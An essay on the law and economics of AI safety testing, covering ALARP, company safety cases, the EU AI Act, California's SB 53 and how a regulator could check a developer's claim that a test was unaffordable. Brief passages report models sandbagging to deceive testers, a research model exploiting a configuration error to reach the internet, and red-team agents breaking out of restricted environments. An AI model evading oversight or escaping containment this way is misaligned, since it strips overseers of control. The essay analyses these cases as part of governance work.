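The legislation requires only what is "reasonably practicable" and does not use the word "gross". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called the requirement of gross disproportion an unjustified gloss on the statute. On his view, the test is much closer to ordinary negligence. The regulators have kept the older interpretation, which ONR's 2025 guide still bases on *Edwards* and later rulings.

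Another objection is that spending $8 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm leaves society $3 million worse off, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere.

The best reply is that the $5 million is only an estimate, usually made by the company that would have to pay for the test. Applying a factor of 2 has the same effect as doubling the estimated chance of the fault from 1% to 2%, which is a modest correction if an honest estimate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. A factor of 10 is harder to defend this way because it means assuming the worst figure in that range. Its defenders must also argue that the people at risk deserve extra protection, perhaps because they gain little from the model.

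If a court followed Lord Mance, the developer in the invented case could probably refuse the $8 million campaign, because on the exact figures it costs more than it is worth. With realistic uncertainty, refusal would be harder to justify. The developer would still have to prove that the chance of the fault was below 1.6%, which it could not do if the evidence were equally consistent with 10%. In an ordinary negligence claim, the same uncertainty would count against the injured person. Much of the strictness of a safety-case regime therefore comes from the burden of proof, and would remain even if the developer had to show only that further testing was disproportionate, rather than grossly disproportionate.

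### Safety cases written by AI companies

AI companies have started to write documents of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases and would review each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.

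A nuclear operator has to satisfy ONR that its safety case is adequate, whereas a company that reviews its own safety case makes that judgement itself. The content of the safety case may also differ. OpenAI describes a safety case as an evidence-based argument about risk, but to meet the ALARP standard, the company would also have to list the further tests it could have run and explain why each would have been grossly disproportionate.

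Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, though it isn't called one. The argument in its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The pilot version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), similarly described the risk in words, as "very low, but not fully negligible".

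Relying on experience with earlier models has a bad precedent. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Anthropic has evidence besides its past experience, but a model more capable than its predecessors may fail in ways that they could not.

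METR's reviewers found weaknesses in the rest of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

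This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

ALARP applies to small risks as well as large ones, so Anthropic would need to show more than that the risk was low. A regulator would ask what better monitoring would cost and why Anthropic had not adopted it. An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also no longer applies once the company trains a more capable one. If safety depended mainly on the safeguards, the company could at least test whether they still worked on the new model.

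More access does not necessarily settle these questions. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain.

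### Using the test without a reliable probability

It is hard to decide whether a precaution is grossly disproportionate when neither the developer nor an independent reviewer can say how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of harm, and better monitoring would reduce its probability by a tenth. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the monitoring is worth $10 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to pay up to $100 million for it. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to $1 million, yet reasonable people could describe either probability as "very unlikely".

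But ALARP does not always require a precise figure. ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative, and a developer often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a certain level. In the invented case, that level depends on the price of the test:

| Test | Chance of finding the fault | Grossly disproportionate if the chance of the fault is below |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 review of test conversations, factor of 2 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
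| $8 million campaign, factor of 2 | 50% | 0.8% |
| $8 million campaign, factor of 10 | 50% | 0.16% |
| $1.4 billion programme, factor of 10 | 100% | 14% |

Hardly any developer could show that its new model had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious fault, so nearly all developers would have to carry out the $10,000 review. A developer could refuse the $1.4 billion programme unless it had strong reason to suspect a fault. A regulator could decide on both tests without knowing whether the chance of a fault was 0.1% or 10%.

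The $8 million campaign is in the range where the estimate matters, so a developer with poor evidence would have to run the test because it could not prove that the test was disproportionate. That seems fair when the test has a good record of finding faults, but it would be unfair if the regulator could demand any experimental method and leave the developer to disprove its value. A developer could reasonably count false alarms, like those in the sandbagging game, as part of the "trouble" of an interpretability audit. A regulator would therefore need some evidence that a test works before requiring the developer to justify not running it.

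Preparing a safety case is expensive. HSE generally treats rules that require safety cases or licences as a last resort because they take so many resources. Demanding one from every student who adapts an open model would make little sense, and ONR already expects the depth of the analysis to match the risk. But that depth would depend on the risk from the model, so the startup could not submit a less thorough case than the $10 billion company for the same model released to the same number of people.

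## How AI laws set testing duties by size and feasibility

AI laws often treat large and small developers differently, mainly in which developers they cover and how much paperwork they demand. None of the laws discussed here excuses a covered developer from a required test for lack of money. But only the European Union's law clearly requires tests. The American state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it.

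### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the main duty, which requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming). The duty has no exception for cost or feasibility.

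The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to comply. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is more demanding than ALARP, under which good practice is normally enough. Companies that sign the code must often use methods at this level unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

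Under the code, testing should also be proportionate to the risk. A developer could therefore argue that an $8 million campaign is excessive if it prevents only $5 million of expected harm. The startup could not use the same argument about the $2 million campaign, because the code compares testing with the risk rather than the developer's budget.

Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also comply in other ways. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

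### Time, computing and staff for evaluators

Under the code, a company must give its evaluators adequate staff, engineering support and "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs and repeats. The $10 billion company that gave its safety team only $1 million could not use that budget as an excuse, because it has committed to setting an adequate one.

Samwald and colleagues also suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. OpenAI allegedly spent one week on safety testing of GPT-4o, a quarter of that time, although it released the model before the code existed. Twenty business days would still be too short for a study like the biology trial in which 153 novices spent about eight weeks on the tasks.

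Under the code, companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging, and evaluators should have access to the model's activations where appropriate. The code does not require an interpretability audit. Given how badly auditors did in the sandbagging game, a company could use the best available techniques and still miss sandbagging.

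Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that cannot afford evaluators does not qualify for this exception. If the company cannot conclude that the risk is acceptable, it must not release the model.

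### Concessions to smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They can also ask the office for help with outside evaluations, so the startup could request the $500,000 it lacks. The office "may provide support or resources" but is not required to.

A company of any size can avoid the cost of an outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to expect materially more risk. The company also needs detailed information about the reference model, including its parameters. This could help a university lab whose model is well behind the frontier, if the lab can get that information.

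### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market, and to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". A repair that engineers know how to make is technically feasible even if the provider cannot pay for it.

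These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards were not ready, which is a feasibility problem for companies of every size. The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

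The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also make allowances for size. A provider's quality-management system should be proportionate to the size of its organisation, but the provider must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". The regulation extends several concessions, including simpler technical documents, to "small mid-caps". A Council of the European Union document describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

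More usefully for the startup, the Omnibus can help it test a system that another provider built. If the startup turns that system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known failures and give it technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers any system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the introductory notes, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system and in line with the state of the art. The notes mention how a provider releases its system, such as through open-source distribution, but not the provider's wealth.

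### American laws based on published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe any test or any minimum amount of testing.

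A developer would therefore have to run the $2 million campaign if it had promised to in its framework, but not if it had promised only a $10,000 review. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could remove a test it no longer wanted to pay for, but it would have to explain this publicly, and the explanation could become evidence in a later lawsuit.

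New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York dropped that prohibition when it brought the law closer to California's.

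Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can catch a company that breaks its promises, but if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

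| Law | Who has the main duties | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation and adversarial testing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of any size | Testing before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publishing and following a framework |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publishing and following a framework, from January 2027 |
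| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A framework from January 2027 and an annual audit from 2028 |

### Thresholds as a substitute for examining a firm's finances

A law with a size threshold settles much of the argument about resources in advance. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. At that level, the $2 million campaign equals about a day and a half of revenue and the $8 million campaign about six days, so the state can reasonably presume that the company can pay.

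Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from escaping the rules by moving its riskiest project into a small subsidiary. Using revenue instead of profit also covers a company like OpenAI, however large its losses. But a new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would not be "large", although it could easily pay for either campaign.

A computing threshold is a less direct measure of wealth. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million. The $2 million campaign would be 1.4% of the training cost at California's threshold but 14% at Europe's, so exceeding Europe's threshold is weaker evidence that a developer can afford to test.

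Computing thresholds also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the European code assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. Otherwise, duties written for the richest developers could apply to companies with far less money.

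### A small developer with a dangerous model

In one version of the invented case, the startup had $20 million one year before release. It could have spent $14 million of that on training and reached the European threshold. It would then have to evaluate its model to the same standard as the $10 billion company, despite having only $1.5 million left. In California, it would be far below both thresholds and would not need to publish anything under SB 53.

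If the startup instead adapted another company's frontier model, it would probably not have the main testing and framework duties under either law. SB 53 covers a person who has used enough computing to train a frontier model, which seems to exclude someone who makes a small change to a finished one. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third of that computing would cost about $46 million at the same assumed prices.

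Yet the adapted model could be just as dangerous. In SB 53, the California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass more laws.

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that is unremarkable in general but unusually good at one dangerous task may not qualify.

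The $1 billion of harm in the invented case might not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk either. The definition requires a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a largely unsupervised cyberattack, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or *more* than $1 billion of property damage. A model that gave fatal medical advice to 100 people in separate conversations would probably fall outside it.

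A developer exempt from these statutes avoids their paperwork and official penalties, but people injured by its model can still bring any claims they would otherwise have, including for negligence. Under the Hand formula, the startup should have run the $2 million campaign whether or not SB 53 applied to it.

### California's rejected duty of reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law, would have imposed a general duty of care on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. They would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

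The bill listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer with little money therefore could not ask a court to compare it only with other poorly funded developers.

Opponents' argument that small developers could not bear such duties was weak on direct costs, because a company that had spent $100 million on training could probably afford a $2 million test. The indirect effects were more worrying. The original developer would have remained responsible for many versions of its model that other people adapted cheaply, so a large company might have stopped releasing open models. Startups and university labs that depended on those models would then have lost them.

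Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. SB 53 replaced the duty of care with duties to publish and report. It kept a reference to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but only as a statement of the legislature's intent.

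MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 all target large frontier developers. Newsom's objection about smaller models therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed, although its publication duty may be less likely than SB 1047's duty of care to make people think every dangerous model is under control.

### Penalties that cost less than the test

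Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it skipped the $2 million testing campaign it had promised and this counted as one violation, it would still save at least $1 million. English sentencing guidelines normally avoid this by adding the money an offender saved to its fine.

Europe's fines for breaking its rules on high-risk AI systems create a similar problem for small companies. The usual maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower amount applies. A startup with €1 million in turnover would pay at most €30,000. The authorities can also order a company to withdraw its system from the market, which would probably worry the startup more.

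### How the statutes could affect a lawsuit

Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a safety statute can prove breach in a negligence claim in many American states. California presumes that a defendant was careless if the violation injured someone the law was meant to protect and the injury was the kind it was meant to prevent. A victim could use this presumption against a company that promised the $2 million campaign in its framework and then skipped it, and she might not have to show that the campaign was worth its cost.

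The company could reply that SB 53 is a transparency law, intended to inform the public and the government rather than to set a standard of care. Even if the court rejected that argument, the victim would still have to prove causation, and the campaign had only a 50% chance of finding the fault. (In Europe, under the new product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective.)

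Complying with a statute usually helps a defendant but is not a complete defence, because safety laws often set only a minimum. Compliance with SB 53 would be fairly weak evidence of care, since the company writes its own framework. Illinois's audits could provide better evidence if the auditors judged whether a company's testing was adequate.

Published frameworks could also help people who sue exempt developers. If most large companies described a certain cheap test in their frameworks, a victim could use this as evidence that a careful developer would have run it. The exempt developer could not defend itself by pointing to its exemption from SB 53, because the legislature exempted small companies to spare them a burden and did not decide that their models were safe without tests.

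### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee in 2025.

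With certification, a developer would know before release how much testing was enough. Specialists would set that standard, instead of a jury that already knew a disaster had happened, and they could update it faster than a legislature could.

One objection is that certifiers would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. A government could revoke the licence of a lax certifier, but it would need enough expertise to recognise one. Another objection is that victims could lose compensation even when a certified developer was careless and the certifier missed it.

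The proposal would also give the startup little reason to spend $2 million on tests to gain protection. The startup has only $1.5 million to lose, so with a 1% chance of a disaster, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $15,000. The $10 billion company faces up to $10 million of expected liability and would have a strong reason to take part. Certification would therefore appeal most to companies that can already afford to test.

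### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block would cover laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

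As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law blocking SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, beginning with an executive order in December 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every such move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

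The wording of any federal law could affect whether injured people can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked tort claims about those devices. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a claim over a boat engine without a propeller guard, partly because the federal statute overrode only a state "law or regulation". If Congress used wording like that of the statute in *Riegel*, a developer might not need to argue that it could not afford a test, because the victim might have no claim.

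## How a regulator could check a claim that testing was not feasible

When a developer tells a regulator that a test was not feasible, most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. No AI regulator appears to have published a method for checking such a claim. But safety and environmental agencies have long dealt with companies that call a precaution too slow or too expensive, and an AI regulator could adapt their methods into seven steps:

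1. Identify the omitted test and who decided to omit it.
2. Price the test independently.
3. Estimate how much it would have improved the chance of finding the fault.
4. Look for cheaper substitutes.
5. Compare the developer's spending on testing with its training budget and with what its peers spend.
6. Vary the assumptions.
7. Choose between more testing, a narrower release and no release.

A regulator could take these steps before a release, or after an accident to work out what the developer should have done.

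### Finding the decision in the records

The regulator has to name a particular test, including the model version, the number of runs and the kind of harm to look for, because no one can estimate the cost of "more testing" in general. The best places to find such a test are the developer's test plans, budget requests and staff messages from before the release.

These records also show whether the developer considered the test it says it could not afford. If the safety team asked for the $2 million campaign and an executive refused, the company knew about the test and chose not to fund it. If nobody proposed the test, the regulator has to ask whether a competent team would have thought of it. An explanation written after the accident is much weaker evidence than these records.

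A developer could get around this step by keeping no records, or by writing memos meant for a future investigator. The regulator can treat a missing record as a sign that nobody considered the test, and can compare memos with evidence that is harder to fake, such as invoices and computing logs. OpenAI has itself called for structured safety documents during frontier training, and a regulator could require these to list the tests the developer rejected, with its reasons.

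An outside evaluator embedded in the company could watch it make its decision about testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and that they should have access like an employee's. He wants legislation to include them. The evaluators would need a way to report directly to the regulator, since an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may be reluctant to criticise it.

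### Pricing the test

The regulator should get its own quote and, like HSE, count only the necessary costs. Outsiders can price at least some tests accurately. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their set of agent benchmarks, and Hugging Face reports that an independent reproduction cost $46,000.

A developer can inflate the cost of a test by choosing an expensive way to run it. Hugging Face cites a comparison of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate set-ups cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient ones that performed about as well in practice. If the $8 million campaign used only the expensive kind of set-up, an efficient version might cost about $1.8 million or less. That would make it worth running to prevent $5 million of expected harm.

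A developer can also inflate its estimate by charging one model the full cost of tools it will use on many. Suppose $6.4 million of the $8 million would go on building a testing tool and $1.6 million on using it. If the developer expects to test four models with the tool, this model's share of the building cost is $1.6 million, and the campaign costs $3.2 million. The regulator, in turn, can underestimate the cost by counting only computing and leaving out the people who design the tests and read the results.

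### Estimating what the test would have added

To find out how good the omitted test is, an independent team could plant faults in copies of the model and have testers use the test to look for them, without telling the testers what the faults are. Only faults that the developer's earlier tests miss should count, because the omitted test adds nothing by finding the others again.

Suppose the earlier tests miss 20 planted faults and the campaign finds 10 of them. The best estimate of its detection rate is 50%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. In the invented case, the campaign would prevent between $2.7 million and $7.3 million of expected harm. The regulator could decide both versions of the case without a more precise figure, because the whole range is above the $2 million cost and below the $8 million cost.

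A developer can make the omitted test look useless by planting faults that are unusually hard to find or by running a weak version of the test. Someone else should therefore plant the faults and run the test. Even then, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Looking for cheaper substitutes

A developer may be right that one test was too expensive, even if a cheaper one would have found the same fault. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, describes an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which members of the public try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Players have spent a combined 25 years on it, over more than a million sessions. A startup could not hire that many red-teamers, but it might persuade people to attack its model for fun.

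Such a game would be a poor way to look for dangerous biological knowledge, because few players could recognise it and the developer would not want to give it to those who could. Developers can exploit such differences between tests by offering a cheap test that looks for a different fault, or by insisting that every substitute is inferior. The regulator can settle many of these disputes by trying both tests on the same deliberately planted faults.

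### Comparing budgets

The physician's essay estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of their research and development budgets on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. It suggests that AI developers should spend at least $1 on such work for every $10 they spend on training.

These are rough estimates. The drug figures include trials that test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, and the AI figures rely partly on unnamed insiders. The suggested ratio gives odd results if a regulator applies it mechanically. A company that spent $139 million on training would have to spend $13.9 million on testing, enough for both the $2 million and the $8 million campaigns. A startup that spent $14 million on training would have to spend only $1.4 million, so it could meet the ratio and still skip a $2 million test that was well worth running.

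Budget comparisons are more useful for deciding which claims to investigate closely. If a company spends 0.2% of its training budget on testing and its closest competitors spend 4%, its claim that it could not afford more deserves suspicion. But a developer can raise its percentage by relabelling ordinary debugging or measurements of ability as safety work, so the regulator would have to define the categories and check reported spending against computing logs. Matching the industry average also doesn't prove that a company spends enough, because, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, the whole industry may be doing too little.

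### Varying the assumptions

The answer may depend on a number that nobody knows well. The table shows how much expected harm the campaign would prevent in the invented case under different assumptions.

| Chance of the fault | Campaign finds it 27% of the time | 50% of the time | 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.8 million | $1.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 1% | $2.7 million | $5 million | $7.3 million |
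| 3% | $8.1 million | $15 million | $21.9 million |

A $2 million campaign is worth its price in seven of the nine cells. An $8 million campaign is worth its price only when the chance of the fault is 3%, and in that case the detection rate doesn't change the result. The regulator should therefore focus on estimating the chance of the fault, perhaps with a small pilot study, rather than measuring the detection rate more precisely.

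Some cells are more likely than others, so finding the test worthwhile in seven of the nine cells does not mean there is a 78% probability that it was worthwhile. A developer could also choose ranges that suit it, or combine the most favourable value of every assumption. To prevent this, the regulator could fix the ranges before anyone calculates the results.

### A narrower release

If the test is worth running and the developer can pay for it, the regulator should require it. If the developer can't pay, or the test would take a year, a narrower release may provide much of the same protection.

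Suppose the fault in the invented case would cause its $1 billion of harm over a year, spread evenly among 100 million users. The developer first releases the model to 1% of them for a month. If the fault is present, it would cause about $830,000 of harm during this stage. Since the chance of the fault is 1%, the expected harm is about $8,300. If the stage has a 50% chance of revealing the fault before everyone else gets the model, it prevents nearly $5 million of expected harm, about as much as the campaign.

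A staged release can also reveal faults that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. A million people who each make 10 requests a day will make 300 million in a month, so a failure that happens once in a million requests would happen about 300 times. Ruling it out before release would take 3 million test runs and cost at least $5.5 million. To notice such failures, the developer needs to monitor the model and make it easy for users to report problems.

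Testing a model on early users only works when harm builds up gradually and the developer can stop it. It would be reckless for a model that might help one early user make a biological weapon. The university lab can't test this way if it publishes its model for download, but it could offer access through its own servers first. Early users should know they are taking part in a test.

The developer can instead limit what people use the model for. Drug companies may market a drug only to the kinds of patient for whom they have good evidence, and the physician's essay argues that a model with too many uses to test should have fewer uses. A startup that has tested its model only on writing software could sell it only for that.

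A "limited preview" is not limited if anyone can join by clicking a button, so before the release begins, the regulator should set the maximum number of users, the length of the stage and the results that would end it. If even a small release could cause a disaster, and nobody can test for that risk, the only remaining option is to withhold the model.

### "More red-teaming would have taken too long"

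To check this claim, the regulator has to separate the amount of work from the calendar time it needed. If the missing red-teaming needed 30 person-weeks, one expert would take 30 weeks, but ten might finish in just over three. Some of the work has to happen in order, since testers cannot check a fix until engineers have made it. Much of the rest could have started on earlier versions of the model. The regulator should also find out who chose the release date and what would have happened if the developer had postponed it.

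Recent events make it harder for large companies to argue that their schedules can't move. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

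OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. Eleven days was therefore long enough for some useful red-teaming, at least for a company that could automate it.

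OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. This delay is closer to the invented case than either training delay, because the invented case is also about whether to release a model that already exists.

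These examples show that large developers can choose to wait, but not that the delays were long enough or that more testing would have found any particular fault. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. A regulator could check by comparing the company's earlier training plan with its computing logs.

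The delays are also weak evidence about small firms. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, so it kept earning money while it waited. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a critique of the idea that AI companies should regulate themselves, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. OpenAI was making large losses, but investors were willing to cover them. If the startup spends $250,000 a month and has nothing to sell yet, a six-week delay costs it $375,000, a quarter of its remaining $1.5 million.

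On this evidence, a regulator should nearly always reject the $10 billion company's claim that it could not wait three weeks for more red-teaming. The startup's claim could be true, but that would only justify asking for help or beginning with a small release, and the startup would have to explain why it had not started testing earlier.

### "Wider evaluation coverage cost too much"

Suppose a developer tested its model in English, sold it in 20 other languages, and then discovered that it gave dangerous advice in some of them. The developer says that testing all 20 would have cost too much.

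At $1.84 a run, the 3,000 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cost about $5,500 per language, or $110,000 for all 20. Even if native speakers added $5,000 per language, the total would be about $210,000, which the startup could pay. It would have a much better argument if the dangerous advice appeared once in a million runs, since ruling out that rate in every language would cost about $110 million.

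The developer might reach a similar figure by multiplying categories. With 20 languages, 50 topics and 10 kinds of user, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would cost $55 million. This is unnecessary, because the tester can draw a random sample from all the combinations within each language and add extra runs on the most dangerous topics.

A single random sample of all use of the model would be cheaper still, but it could miss the problem. A language that accounts for 1% of use would get about 30 of the 3,000 runs, and 30 runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 10%. A fair test therefore needs a minimum number of runs for each language. If the developer will not pay for that minimum, it can leave the language out of the release.

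### When the developer says it had no money

If the price is right and no cheaper test exists, the developer may still say that it lacked the money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often hears similar pleas from polluters and has built computer models to check them. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists what each one needs:

| Model | What it estimates | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
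| ABEL | Whether a company or partnership can afford compliance, cleanup or a penalty | Three to five years of federal tax returns |
| INDIPAY | The same for an individual | A financial questionnaire and one to five years of tax returns |
| BEN | What a violator gained by delaying or avoiding the cost of compliance | The cost of compliance, and the dates of the violation, compliance and penalty payment |

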